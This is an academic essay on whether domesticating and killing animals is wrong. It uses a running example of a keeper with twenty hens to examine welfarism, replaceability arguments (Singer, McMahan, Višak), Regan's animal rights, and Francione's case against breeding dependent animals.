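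The Council drew the line earlier and, ALAW reports, opposed any breeding that would reduce farm animals' sentience. Its example was a pig that could not feel pain and did not respond to other pigs. Many people share this reaction, but it is hard to justify by weighing only the pig's good and bad experiences. Such a pig would miss some pleasures of a good life, but it would be better off than a pig living in pain in a crowded shed. The Council must either value something besides experience or fear what farmers would do to pigs that could not feel pain.

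Rollin's idea of telos therefore cannot show that domestication is inherently unjust. Domestication changes animals' natures over many generations, and each new nature brings its own standard of good treatment. Telos gives grounds for objecting when a keeper frustrates a modern hen's wishes, but not for objecting that her wishes differ from a junglefowl's.

### The mixed community

In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), the British philosopher Mary Midgley argued that human communities have always included animals. People could domesticate dogs, horses and cattle because these animals were already social and could learn to understand human signals, and because people could learn to read the animals' moods. A shepherd has to treat a dog as someone with a point of view, or the dog will be no use with the sheep. Midgley held that people have special duties to the animals they live with, much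 as they do to their families and neighbours.

In 1988, the American environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott tentatively framed this as an "evolved and unspoken social contract" between people and domesticated animals, which people break when they treat the animals as machines, as Palmer (1997) explains in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*. A smallholder who knows each of her hens might keep this contract, but a company with 50,000 hens in a shed probably doesn't.

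Callicott also argued that condemning the relationship means condemning the very being of domesticated animals, since it made them what they are. But someone can object to puppy farms without condemning the puppies. Belonging to the mixed community is a good reason to treat domesticated animals differently from wild ones, but it doesn't settle what the terms of the relationship should be. Human communities have included servants and slaves, who were members of the household and often close to the family.

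### Whether domestication was a bargain

The American writer Stephen Budiansky argued in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) that animals chose domestication as much as people did. On his account, some wild animals came to human settlements for food and protection and gradually lost the fear and defences that had kept them alive in the wild. The strategy worked, in that domesticated species have multiplied while many wild ones have declined. People break this bargain if they give their animals less shelter or protection than the animals would have had in the wild.

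This history is plausible for some animals. Junglefowl seem to have come to the rice fields by themselves, and cats probably came for the mice. But there are several rival accounts of how domestication began, and Palmer doubts the evidence will ever show which is right.

Even if Budiansky is right about the history, it is unclear what the animals agreed to. Francione replies in the Abolitionist Approach essay that wolves who stayed near people for food were free to come and go and to live as wolves. It is absurd to infer that they consented to their descendants becoming pugs and teacup poodles. A wolf who takes scraps from a camp shows that it wants the scraps. It cannot foresee what breeders will do thousands of years later, and even if it could, it would have no more authority to agree on behalf of unborn animals than people have to sell their great-grandchildren into service.

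Political philosophers have faced a similar problem with the social contract, since hardly anyone remembers agreeing to be governed. Some reply that people consent tacitly by accepting the benefits of living under a government. Others say it is enough that rational people would have agreed. Palmer rejects both replies in the case of animals because most domesticated animals have no other way to live. Thomas Hobbes allows subjects to disobey a ruler who threatens their lives, but a hen cannot withdraw from the arrangement when her keeper comes to kill her. Palmer argues that talk of consent is meaningless when there is no alternative, and that it makes human power over animals look more legitimate than it is.

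Palmer's objection applies better to some animals than to others. A modern meat chicken could not survive in the woods, but many cats can leave a house and some do. The Swedish philosopher Sofia Jeppsson notes in *Animal rights, domestic animals, and self-domestication* (2025) that wild animals still choose to live near people. Foxes make dens in gardens, and roe deer graze in Scandinavian suburbs a few metres from passers-by, although people hunt both. Jeppsson doesn't think this gives anyone a right to kill, use or micromanage them. But it is evidence that some animals want what human settlements offer, so keeping all animals away from people would also impose a human choice on them.

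Defenders of the bargain can also argue that domestication is justified if it benefits both sides, even though the animals never agreed to it. Sailors who rescue an unconscious man from the sea do not need his permission, and they do nothing wrong if they also benefit because he turns out to be a good cook.

This reply must first show that the animals gain. Budiansky points to the success of domesticated species, but Palmer asks whether we would say humanity was thriving if invaders from space bred huge numbers of us to be fat and docile. The test is how individual animals fare, which varies a great deal. A pet may give up some freedom and get food and protection for life, while a farmed pig gets them for only a few months before slaughter.

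But even if the animals do gain, their treatment may still be unfair. The rescued cook is better off than if he had drowned, whether the captain pays him a wage and puts him ashore at the next port or keeps him in the galley for life on ship's biscuit. Both arrangements are to mutual advantage, but only the first is fair. Consent helps to rule out the second, because the cook can refuse to work until he gets better terms. A hen cannot bargain, so her keeper sets the terms, and many different terms would benefit them both. Mutual advantage without consent may show that some relationship with her is acceptable. To judge this particular one, we need a separate standard of fair treatment, such as the Council's scale, and the supposed bargain then adds little.

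### What welfarism can and cannot condemn

Welfarists can condemn much of what farmers do now, including crowded sheds, painful mutilations, isolation, and breeding that produces birds whose legs cannot carry them. In the table for hens, the top mark for breeding goes to farmers who put the birds' long-term health above egg production, and none of the twelve farms in the trial earned it. Welfarists can also worry about who has power over the animals. The Council argued that the government should act as an independent guardian of farm animals' welfare, because farmers have a financial interest in how they treat their animals.

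The British political theorist Robert Garner holds a view, known as protectionism, that permits some animal use but is still demanding. He argues that animals have a right not to suffer. Using them could in theory be compatible with that right, but he concedes that farming is unlikely ever to reduce suffering enough. He supports gradual reform for its own sake. Francione calls this "new welfarism" and thinks reforms reassure people that they can keep using animals with a clear conscience. Garner answers that Francione has not shown this, and that reforms make people take animals' interests more seriously. Their disagreement is partly about how reforms affect public opinion, which evidence could help to settle.

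Welfarists cannot object to control that causes no suffering and takes away no pleasure. Suppose the keeper in version B moves the fence so that the hens lose a corner of the field. If one of them paces along the wire trying to get back, a welfarist has a reason to object. The keeper could move the fence back, or could breed only from the hens who never wander until, after some generations, none of the flock wants to go near the wire. Breeding would also remove the welfarist's objection, even though it would give the keeper more control over the hens. Cochrane would not be troubled by the fence itself, because he thinks that animals have no basic interest in liberty. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what a contented hen loses by being unable to leave.

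## Does painless killing wrong an animal that has lived well? The debate from 1975

In version A of our example, the keeper gives the twenty hens a good life and kills each of them painlessly at age three. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism (the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall), would probably have seen nothing wrong with this. Delon recounts in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* that in 1789 Bentham condemned tormenting animals but thought people could eat them, because they "are never the worse for being dead".

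Farmers take away much of an animal's possible life. Chickens can live about eight years, but farmers usually kill them before they are one. Pigs can live about fifteen years, but farmers usually kill them at six months (McMahan 2015, *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*). Even our generous keeper takes more than half of each hen's possible life. Philosophers disagree about how much this loss matters to the hen, and about whether another hen's life can make up for it.

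### Replaceability

Peter Singer has answered the second question both ways. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he agreed with Henry Salt that creating new animals confers no benefit that could offset killing. Delon reports that Singer changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics* (1979) because of Parfit's arguments about choosing who will exist. In that book, Singer defended replaceability, the claim that killing an animal painlessly is no loss overall if an equally happy one takes its place. He applied it only to animals that are conscious but not self-aware.

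Whether a utilitarian should accept replaceability depends on whose welfare counts. On the total view, people should produce as much welfare as possible, including by creating new beings. On the prior-existence view, they should do the best they can for those who already exist or will exist whatever they decide. If the keeper will hatch a new chick only after killing an old hen, the chick's future happiness counts in favour of the killing on the total view but not on the prior-existence view.

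Singer compared animals, on the total view, to vessels that hold something valuable. If one breaks, nothing is lost as long as the contents go into another. He warned against taking this too literally, since pleasure cannot exist without someone to feel it, but Tom Regan centred an attack on utilitarianism on the image. Miguel's *Against Animal Replaceability* explains why replaceability troubles utilitarians who want to protect animals. A farm with good conditions and careful slaughter could easily meet the requirements for replacement, so their theory may offer animals little protection against being killed.

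The argument also applies to some humans. In the National Humanities Center's extract from the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer imagines parents who order a clone of each newborn child as a future organ donor. Scientists alter the clones as embryos so that their minds never develop beyond infancy. The clones live happily until surgeons kill them painlessly, and the money from their organs pays for the next generation of clones. Singer thinks that anyone who defends meat on the grounds that animals are replaceable must also defend this practice, unless they favour humans simply for being human. Most people would find the practice horrifying, which is a reason to doubt the argument for meat as well.

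### Why Singer thought self-awareness mattered

Singer was then a preference utilitarian, who thought people should satisfy preferences as far as possible rather than maximise pleasure. Death would frustrate a student's preference to finish her degree, but a hen who lives entirely in the moment has no preference that death would frustrate. She falls asleep expecting nothing of the morning and wakes with no memory of the night before. If the keeper killed her in her sleep and a different hen woke up, neither bird would be aware of any difference from one hen sleeping and waking.

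The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this does not protect people either. A preference utilitarian already accepts that other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, and Hart saw no reason why the preferences of a newly created person couldn't outweigh it too.

Singer replied that creating a preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing in itself. We don't make people thirsty so that we can give them water. On this "debit view", a new preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero. A new person's satisfied preferences therefore cannot make up for killing someone who wanted to live.

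But everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied. If unsatisfied preferences count against a life and satisfied ones never count in its favor, even a very happy life has slightly negative value overall, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer added in 2011 that some things, such as happiness, are good whether or not anyone has a preference for them.

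McMahan (2025) argues that this addition brings Hart's problem back. If the happiness in a child's life cannot outweigh the preferences that the child will never satisfy, having children is wrong. But if it can, the happiness in enough new lives can also outweigh one person's frustrated desire to live. The argument seems right, and Singer has more or less conceded it. In his *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics* (2025), Singer says that McMahan ably shows the difficulties of the 2011 position, and that he himself was already having doubts about preference utilitarianism when the book was due at the publisher.

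Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian, who holds that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. He set out this view with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in 2014. Combined with the total view, it makes people replaceable in principle too, though they are harder to replace because their lives are richer and killing them has worse side effects. But Singer does not seem fully settled on the total view. In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), he was still unsure whether it is good to create happy animals and whether this could justify killing them, according to a passage a reader quotes under *Review of Animal Liberation Now*. In the 2025 foreword, he leaves it to younger philosophers to answer his critics.

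### What animals know of the future

Singer's original argument applies only to animals with no desires about the future, and hens may have such desires. The philosopher Lori Gruen, commenting on the 2011 extract, pointed out that chickens choose a nest site and gather material for it, and that a cow will cross a field to reach better grass. If someone kills the cow on her way, her desire goes unsatisfied, even if she has no concept of death. Gruen concluded that any animal with a desire that takes time to satisfy has an interest in staying alive long enough to satisfy it.

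Singer largely accepted this. In his reply, published in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life* (2011), he said that he now saw animals' ability to anticipate the future as a matter of degree, where he had earlier drawn a sharp line. He thought that painlessly killing an animal like Gruen's cow would be wrong, but less wrong than killing someone with a clearer and longer view of her own future. He also cited studies that appear to show scrub jays, birds of the crow family, anticipating the future. In one such experiment, by Nicola Clayton's group at Cambridge, jays learned that they would get no breakfast in one of two rooms. When given food in the evening, they stored more of it in that room.

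Storing food is a speciality of jays, so the experiment is weak evidence about hens. Hens will work hard to reach a nest, which shows that they have strong desires, but this is evidence about desires for the next few minutes or hours, not for years ahead. A hen on her way to lay an egg probably wants something that her death would prevent. She is much less likely to want to be alive at the age of eight. If killing were wrong only because it frustrates desires, a careful keeper could avoid most of the wrong by waiting until the hen had laid, eaten and gone to roost.

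Some philosophers think that death harms only those with what Bernard Williams called categorical desires, which give someone a reason to stay alive. A desire to see one's children grow up is categorical, while a desire for water usually matters only if one will be alive anyway. Christopher Belshaw argues that cows have no categorical desires, so death does not harm them in a way that matters morally. Ben Bradley replies that cows do have them and that death could harm cows even if they didn't. The two debate this in *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, a 2015 collection. Sebo notes in a review of the book that even Belshaw makes a possible exception for elephants, chimpanzees, whales and some birds.

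### Death as the loss of future good

Bradley's second reply rests on the deprivation account, according to which death is bad for someone because it deprives them of good life they would otherwise have had. Regan held a version of it in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). On this account, death is bad for a hen if she would have enjoyed next summer, even if she never thought about it.

The way people treat their pets supports this. Owners put dogs through painful operations to give them several more years, and most of us think this can be good for the dog. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, argues that these operations would make no sense if an animal's future hardly mattered. If avoiding suffering were far more important than living, the kindest thing would be to kill every animal painlessly before it could suffer.

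But the deprivation account also implies that the earlier a death comes, the worse it is. Someone who dies at twenty loses less life than a human embryo that dies just after conception, assuming that we begin to exist at conception, yet hardly anyone thinks the embryo's death is the greater misfortune. McMahan therefore proposes the time-relative interest account, on which how bad a death is depends both on how much good it takes away and on how strongly the individual who dies is connected, through such things as memory, desires and intentions, to the later self who would have enjoyed that good. A woman of twenty has plans for her thirties and will remember being twenty, whereas an embryo has no such links to its future and most animals have only weak ones.

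The account has a problem when an animal's future is mostly bad. McMahan imagines an animal that will soon die painlessly unless someone saves it. If it lives, it will have a few happy days, then five years in which it feels neither good nor bad, then weeks of intense suffering that nobody can prevent. Because the happiness comes much sooner than the suffering, discounting the future seems to imply that we should save the animal, which would be cruel. McMahan responds that people have a full-strength reason to prevent a miserable future, even if the animal is barely connected to it now, just as they have a strong reason not to create a miserable animal. This deals with the case, but the discount then applies only to happiness, and justifying that difference requires solving the old puzzle about creating happy and miserable beings.

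### Višak's case against replaceability

Tatjana Višak argues that utilitarians can reject replaceability without giving animals rights or discounting anything. Her dissertation, Višak (2011), *Killing happy animals*, compares the total and prior-existence views and finds both coherent. A utilitarian can therefore choose the prior-existence view, on which a new hen cannot compensate for killing another. Višak later defended a version of this view, on which welfare matters because it is good or bad for someone. Singer, whom she had criticized, praised the book based on this work as a challenge to those who believe in replacement, in a comment on the publisher's page for *Killing Happy Animals*.

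Sebo reports that Shelly Kagan defends the total view against Višak and accepts that it makes animals replaceable if they have no desires about the future. One reason to side with Kagan is that the prior-existence view, like Salt's view, seems to allow people to create miserable beings. McMahan rejects the prior-existence view partly for this reason, and Heikkinen doubts that Višak can explain why it would be wrong to choose a worse-off child over a better-off one.

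These are serious objections to the prior-existence view, but they do not establish replaceability. In Parfit's cases of the healthier and the sicklier child, the same number of children exist either way. McMahan points out that replacement is different, because the alternative to creating the new individual is to create nobody. Saving a woman of twenty who will then live to eighty adds sixty years of good life, and so does creating a new person who will live to sixty, but very few people would think the reasons equally strong. So even if we ought to create the better-off of two possible hens, it does not follow that creating a hen makes up for killing one.

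### One hen, with and without a replacement

We can compare these accounts by putting numbers on the death of one hen in version A. She is killed at three and could have lived to eight. Suppose each year on good pasture is worth 10 units of welfare to her, so that killing her deprives her of 50 units. If the keeper replaces her with a young hen, and replaces that hen in turn when she dies at three, the replacements together also enjoy 50 units over the same five years.

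The time-relative account also depends on how strongly the hen is connected to her future. Suppose the connection is 40% for the next year, then 30%, 20%, 10% and zero. Her interest in living is then worth 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0, or 10 units. McMahan gives no such figures, and nobody knows the right ones.

| Account | Killed, not replaced | Killed and replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Loss of 50 | No net loss |
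| Prior-existence view | Loss of 50 | Loss of 50 |
| Deprivation account | She loses 50 | She still loses 50 |
| Time-relative account | Her interest counts for 10 | Her 10 against a weaker reason to create the new hens |
| Singer in 2011, if she has no desires about the future | Loss of 50 | No net loss |
| Singer in 2011, if she has such desires | Loss of 50 and a frustrated desire | The frustrated desire remains |

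The deprivation account addresses only how bad death is for the hen. Someone who holds the total view can accept it and still say the new hens' 50 units make up for her loss, while Regan thinks a gain to other animals cannot justify violating her rights.

The total view can even make killing a duty. If illness in old age would make her last three years worth only 6 units each, she has 38 units left to enjoy, while replacements would have 50. Sparing her would then lower the total by 12 units. Singer's teacher R. M. Hare accepted this kind of reasoning. Delon explains that on Hare's view people not only may but ought to replace animals whenever this produces the best result.

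On the time-relative account, the result depends on how strong the reason to create happy animals is. In the 2025 essay, McMahan holds that this reason exists but is weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to someone who already has an interest in it. If it is a tenth as strong, the replacements' 50 units count for 5, and the hen's interest outweighs them. If it is a quarter as strong, they count for 12.5, and the keeper may replace her. McMahan concludes that animals without self-awareness can be replaceable, because their interest in living is weak, much weaker than people's, and the moral rule against killing them is also weaker than the rule against killing people.

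This is a change from 2008, when McMahan gave little or no weight to creating happy animals and judged humane slaughter by comparing the animal's interest in living with the diners' interest in eating it. The diners' interest is only the extra pleasure they get from meat compared with a good meal made from plants. In our example, one unit is about five weeks of a hen's good life. If she feeds four people, each gets a few minutes of slightly greater pleasure, which is very unlikely to add up to 10 units. Even with a steep discount, the taste of chicken does not justify killing her, so a defender of the farm has to rely on the replacements.

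### Animals that die on schedule

Defenders of humane farming sometimes reply that we should judge the practice as a whole, including both the killing and the life the hen would not otherwise have had. McMahan answers that a good policy does not make each later act within it right, and gives an example from nuclear deterrence. It might be permissible to build a device that would automatically destroy an attacker's country, if it were very likely to prevent an attack. But if a country had only threatened to retaliate and the threat had failed, carrying it out would kill millions for nothing. *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter* (Mund, 2023) also rejects the principle that an act is permissible if it belongs to a practice that makes the animal better off.

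The nuclear example suggested to McMahan a way around his own objection. Imagine that scientists create a breed of animal with genes that make it die suddenly, in good health, at the age when its meat tastes best. Farmers give the animals a contented life and collect the bodies, but nobody kills them. The act that creates each animal also causes its early death. No animal could have lived longer, because an animal without those genes would have been a different animal.

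McMahan finds it hard to see what could be wrong with this. If he is right, a short life does not in itself wrong an animal. If two hens had equally happy lives of three years, only the one whose keeper killed her would have a complaint, because only she could have lived longer.

The human version is much harder to accept. Suppose scientists created people with genes that made them die in good health at fifty, so that their organs could save younger patients. Most of us would think this wrong even if the people had happy lives and donated their organs freely. McMahan cannot find a good explanation for why. Creating these people does not seem to violate a right, since a couple whose every possible child would die at fifty would do no wrong by having one. The inequality of creating a class of people with shorter lives might be unjust, but he doubts that it is bad enough to explain our reaction.

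He then asks how we would react if the genes had appeared by chance. We would want to help parents avoid passing the genes on to their children, but might welcome them in cattle as a source of meat without slaughter. McMahan is not sure that we should trust this difference in our reactions, which may only show that we are used to thinking of animals as food. If we think the human scheme is wrong, we have some reason to suspect that the animal one is too. The objection would then have to be to the decision to create such animals, since nothing that happens to them afterwards is against their interests.

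### What this settles about domestication

The argument against replacement seems stronger than the argument for it. Most of us would not accept the organ bank, and Parfit's cases do not show that a new life can make up for a killing. The main uncertainty is how much a hen loses by being killed, which depends partly on facts about her mind that nobody has established. But the keeper takes away five good years, and a meal is a poor reason to do that, even if those years count for much less than five years of a person's life.

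If this is right, version A is wrong, and so is nearly all animal farming, including most egg and dairy farming. Farmers kill male chicks and calves because they won't produce eggs or milk, and kill the females when their production falls. A few dairy farms don't kill calves or take them from their mothers, as *Review of Animal Liberation Now* mentions, but their milk costs more.

The keeper in Version B does none of this killing and bears the expense of keeping older hens. McMahan argues that anyone who creates a dependent animal takes on a duty to look after it, so the keeper may not stop feeding a hen when she stops laying or turn her loose in the woods. Keeping hens to the age of eight also means breeding fewer of them. A flock of twenty needs six or seven new hens a year if each dies at three, but only two or three if each lives to eight. A ban on killing would therefore make domestication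 smaller and more expensive, but would not end it.

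## The abolitionist case for ending domesticated breeding, from 1983

Francione thinks people should stop breeding domesticated animals such as dogs and hens, even if the animals would be left to die of old age instead of being killed for food. The best-known theory of animal rights, which Tom Regan set out in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), implies that farming is wrong but does not clearly imply that all such breeding is.

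### Regan on treating animals as resources

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, an essay summarising his book of the same name, Regan (1985) argues for animal rights by rejecting simpler views one at a time. One is the view that a man who kicks his neighbour's dog wrongs only the neighbour, who is upset or owns the dog. By similar reasoning, Regan argues, someone who tortured a young child would wrong only the adults who cared about her. He concludes that we owe some things to the child herself and, because the dog also feels pain, to the dog as well.

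Utilitarians accept that we have duties to animals, but Regan objects that they treat individuals as mere vessels for experiences. He imagines Aunt Bea, a cranky, rich old woman who wants to go on living. If her nephew has her killed and gives much of her money to a children's hospital, total welfare may rise. Regan thinks the killing is plainly wrong, and concludes that Aunt Bea has "inherent value", which does not depend on her happiness or her usefulness to others. He argues that everyone who has this value must have it equally, because otherwise a genius would have a stronger claim to respect than a fruit seller.

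Regan then argues that individuals have inherent value because they are subjects of a life, which requires memory and expectation as well as feeling. Inherent value cannot depend on reason or language, because some humans lack them. Many animals are subjects of a life, so they have the same right to respectful treatment as people, and nobody may treat them as resources.

In 1983, Regan applied the theory only to mentally normal mammals aged one year or more. Taken literally, this would leave out all hens, because they are birds, and most farmed pigs, because they do not live that long. In the preface to a new edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) explains that he had picked animals that would qualify wherever the true line fell. By then he thought there was abundant reason to include birds, and that fish might qualify too.

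One reader of the preface objected that memory and expectation come in degrees, so it is odd for the value that rests on them to be all or nothing. Regan distinguishes how well a life goes, which varies, from the value of the individual living it, which does not. This makes his view clearer but doesn't fully answer the objection. He can set a threshold for this value even though mental abilities vary, but he still has to justify it. The problem also affects human equality, since people's mental abilities differ too.

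For Regan, a veal calf's pain and loneliness make its treatment worse, but the basic wrong is that the farmer treats the calf as a resource, and giving it more straw does not change that. Regan therefore calls for an end to commercial animal agriculture. On his view, the keeper in version A, who kills her hens for other people's dinners, clearly violates the hens' rights.

Version B is harder. If the keeper runs an egg business and makes every decision about the flock to suit the business, Regan would probably say she treats the hens as a renewable resource. But she may instead like having hens around and intend to keep them whether or not they lay. She would still control them, but parents also control their children without treating them as resources.

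In *The ARZone Interview* (2011), Regan himself said that companion animals are in some ways like permanent children, because the day never comes when they pack their bags and move out. He let his dogs run free in a park and put them on a lead near traffic. He thought people who take in a dog must sometimes limit her freedom for her own good, though some owners overdo it. Regan did not present this lasting dependence as a wrong. But he was explaining how to live with dogs who already exist, and someone could agree with all of it and still think nobody should breed more.

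### Whether welfare laws can protect property

Francione holds that any sentient animal has a right not to be property, a less demanding standard than Regan's. Regan thought that a being with separate moments of pleasure and pain, and no self to connect them, could not have a right to life, because there would be nobody to have the right. Francione disagrees in *Why I Did Not Sign the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation*, a 2022 essay on Abolitionist Approach, arguing that even an animal living in an eternal present is aware of itself in each second and so has an interest in the next.

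Francione (1996), in *Animals as Property*, explains that Western legal systems divide the world into persons, who can have rights, and things, which cannot, and that they class animals as things. Anti-cruelty laws forbid "unnecessary" suffering, which seems to require a court to weigh the owner's benefit against the animal's pain. Francione calls this arrangement "legal welfarism" and thinks the owner almost always wins because only the owner has rights, including the right to use her property.

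Francione argues that in practice, courts treat suffering as necessary if it helps people use animals in an accepted way. Once the law allows people to eat beef, castrating and dehorning cattle count as necessary if farmers think this makes the animals fitter for that use, and nobody has to show that eating beef is itself necessary. The Massachusetts Bay Colony passed North America's first anti-cruelty law in 1641, and every American state now has one, but almost all of these laws exempt farming, hunting and experiments.

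An animal's price also affects whether its owner treats it or has it killed. In Abolitionist Approach's *Excerpt from Introduction to Animal Rights*, Francione recalls taking a sick hamster to an emergency vet. The vet, whose minimum fee was $50, asked why he would spend that much when he could buy a new hamster for about $3. Francione paid, but he could lawfully have had the hamster killed. Similarly, if a farmer's lame hen is worth £5 and treatment costs £60, a law against leaving her in pain may lead the farmer to kill her.

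Still, owners cannot do whatever they like to their pets. *Pets and Slavery* (2016), a blog post replying to Francione and his fellow legal scholar Anna Charlton, argues that the ordinary idea of having a pet already rules out treating it as mere property. If someone carved up a pet for fun, we would want them locked up. An English case supports this. After the footballer Kurt Zouma kicked and slapped his own cat, the court gave him 180 hours of community service and banned him from keeping cats for five years, whereas he would not have lost the right to own a car by kicking his own.

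Francione agrees that the footballer Zouma did wrong by kicking his cat, but points out that the RSPCA, the animal charity that prosecuted Zouma, also licenses a label for meat. He can explain the conviction, since kicking a cat serves no accepted purpose. So the law protects animals from some of their owners' cruelty, but much less when the cruelty is profitable.

This does not show that property cannot have real protection. The American legal scholar David Favre thinks animals can hold legal rights while remaining property. In *Living Property* (2010), he proposes a separate legal category for them and notes that anti-cruelty and trust laws already take some of their interests into account.

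Francione and Favre disagree less than it seems, given the reforms Francione supports. In the 1996 essay, he supports banning particular uses of animals, such as testing weapons on them, because a ban recognises an interest that nobody may trade away for human benefit. He thinks a rule requiring bigger laboratory cages does not. Francione sees such bans as beginning to undo animals' status as property, while under Favre's proposal an animal could have such rights and still be property. If an owner could not kill an animal, neglect it or sell it for slaughter, it might not matter much whether the animal was still legally classed as property.

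The property argument helps explain why welfare laws have done so little on farms, but it doesn't show that they could never do more. It also gives no reason not to breed animals that nobody would own.

### The argument from dependence

Francione needs another argument for that, which he gives in *Animal Rights and Domesticated Nonhumans*, a 2007 essay on Abolitionist Approach. He opposes breeding dogs even if they were no longer property, could not be used as guards or show animals, and could be killed only in circumstances where at least some of us would accept assisted suicide for a human.

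His reason is that a dog depends on people to decide when she eats, sleeps, exercises and relieves herself. Unlike most children, she never outgrows this dependence. She belongs neither to the wild nor fully to human society, and even the kindest owner is only a benevolent master. In the more recent essay on Abolitionist Approach, Francione adds that breeders made animals dependent on purpose, because submissive animals are easier to use.

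Few philosophers have accepted this. *Pets, power, and legitimacy* quotes Donaldson and Kymlicka's judgement that Francione's position is "not intellectually sustainable". Healey and Pepper, who also oppose keeping pets, base their own case on the power keepers hold over their animals.

Some of the argument's factual claims are too broad. For instance, most of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and no one decides when they sleep, though they still depend on the food and rubbish that people leave.

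### The last two dogs and the dogs in the house

Francione's best-known example is his refusal to let the last two dogs in the world breed. In *Introduction to Animal Rights*, he argued that breeding them would perpetuate dogs' status as property. Someone who wanted to abolish that status could have replied that the puppies should not be property. In the 2007 version, Francione still refuses to let the dogs breed even on the assumption that every future dog will have a loving home.

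The change makes the example a better test of the argument from dependence, because neglect can no longer explain the refusal to let the dogs breed. But the two dogs are also the last of their kind, and someone who wants to let them breed may just be sad about a world without dogs. A better example would be a couple deciding whether their two dogs should have a litter when millions of other dogs remain and the couple can guarantee every puppy a good home for life. If it would still be wrong to let the dogs breed, neglect can't be the reason, and any hesitation to call it wrong can't come from a wish to save dogs from extinction.

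Francione wants people to care for the domesticated animals now alive. Letting dogs wander the streets, he says, would be as irresponsible as letting small children do so. In *Pets*, Francione (2012) asks readers to adopt or foster animals if they can. In *Essay on Domestication and Pet Ownership*, Francione and Charlton (2016) count caring for "nonhuman refugees" among the most important things an activist can do, along with being vegan and persuading others to become vegan. People would also have to prevent new births, which raises further objections about sterilisation and the extinction of breeds.

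Francione and Charlton lived with six rescued dogs when they wrote about pets for the magazine Aeon. They loved the dogs but believed the animals "should not have existed in the first place", according to a passage quoted in the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *Pets enrich our lives, and we enrich theirs*. They could hold both views, much as a doctor can devote herself to patients with injuries that nobody should have caused.

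The comparison with refugees is less convincing. A refugee had a home and would probably have been better off if the war had never happened, whereas a rescued dog has no earlier home to miss and would not have existed without domestication. Also, no one infers from the hardships of refugees that they should not have children.

### Creating humans to be companions

A better argument for Francione's view starts with a hypothetical about people. In the recent essay on Abolitionist Approach, he writes that scientists may soon be able to create people with chosen mental and physical traits. Suppose they created people without families who would always depend on others, so that these people could keep someone company or do a few jobs around the house. Francione expects most of us to reject this absolutely. Anyone who rejects it but accepts breeding dogs for company has to explain the difference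 without just saying that dogs are not human.

In *Pets and Dependency*, the philosopher Jessica du Toit imagines a similar case, in which a programme breeds people with severe cognitive impairments to live in other people's homes as companions. Nearly everyone would object, but perhaps because the programme deliberately creates impaired people, rather than because those people will be dependent. A healthy dog is not an impaired wolf, so the objection might not apply to breeding dogs.

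Du Toit therefore changes the example to chimpanzees bred to be as intelligent as wild ones but far more docile. They cannot live without people, and their keepers look after them well. She expects some people to see nothing wrong with creating these chimpanzees and others to still be troubled by it. She concludes that we cannot yet say whether the objection from dependence succeeds. But she also argues that as long as there are more companion animals than homes, people should stop breeding them, which is what Francione wants for now.

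Du Toit may give up too soon, because we can change other details of the story and see whether our reactions change. Suppose in one version a company breeds the docile chimpanzees to sell as pets, and in another, conservationists breed them because the forest has gone and only animals at ease near people can survive. The chimpanzees are equally dependent in both versions, but most people would probably find the first much worse.

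### What could make creating dependents wrong

The people Francione imagines in his human case are dependent, will remain so for life, were designed that way, and exist to serve. The table separates these features by comparing his case with some others.

| Case | Dependent on others | For life | Designed to be the way they are | Meant to serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary baby | Yes | No | No | No |
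| Francione's created companion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same person, created with a trust fund and no duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A capable adult, created to love doing her maker's housework | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hen in version B, if the keeper wants nothing from her | Yes | Yes | By earlier breeders | No |

Dependence alone cannot make domestication wrong, since every baby is dependent. We usually think a baby's dependence gives her parents duties, and *Duties to Companion Animals*, an article in *Res Publica*, treats an animal's dependence the same way.

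Du Toit understands Francione to be arguing partly that an animal so dependent on people runs a high risk of a short and miserable life. This is a good reason to worry about actual pets, many of whom end up in shelters, but people can reduce the risk. Suppose the hens' keeper arranges for a neighbour to take over if she fails, and a charity if the neighbour fails. If each has a one in twenty chance of letting the hens down, and the chances are independent, all three will fail only once in 8,000 cases. Du Toit removes the risk from her examples by assuming reliable keepers, so any remaining objection must be to something other than risk.

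It may matter that people create the dependence deliberately, but their purpose seems to matter more. A hen would be no better off if her ancestors had become dependent by accident. LSE's *Pets and power* (2025) argues that some vulnerability is a normal part of life, but that we may criticise social arrangements that create more of it, because nobody should expose others to risk without good reason. This seems right, but parents also create vulnerable beings deliberately, and most of us think they can have a good reason.

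The permanence of the animals' dependence looks more promising as an objection. We accept parents' control over a child partly because it prepares her to run her own life and tell them what they got wrong. A father who kept a healthy daughter from learning to read or handle money, so that she would never leave him, would wrong her terribly. But he would be taking away independence she could have had. A keeper doesn't take this from a hen, because a bird able to manage without people would have been a different bird. Many people also need care all their lives. Francione's critics accuse him of demeaning them, but he replies that human dependence is different in kind and does not take away a person's basic rights.

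The remaining feature is being created to serve. If the created companion has a trust fund and no duties, we might wonder why anyone created her, but the scheme is much less repellent. The capable adult who loves doing her maker's housework is more disturbing, even though she could look after herself. This suggests that Francione's human case disturbs us more because the people in it are created to serve than because they are dependent.

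But it cannot be wrong simply to want something from the beings one creates. Farming families have often had children partly because they needed help, and few people think this alone wronged the children, as long as they could grow up and leave. It seems worse to design someone's character so that she will not mind being used. This is close to Regan's idea of treating someone as a resource, except that it begins before she exists. It also fits Francione's complaint that people make animals dependent so that they will be submissive and easier to control.

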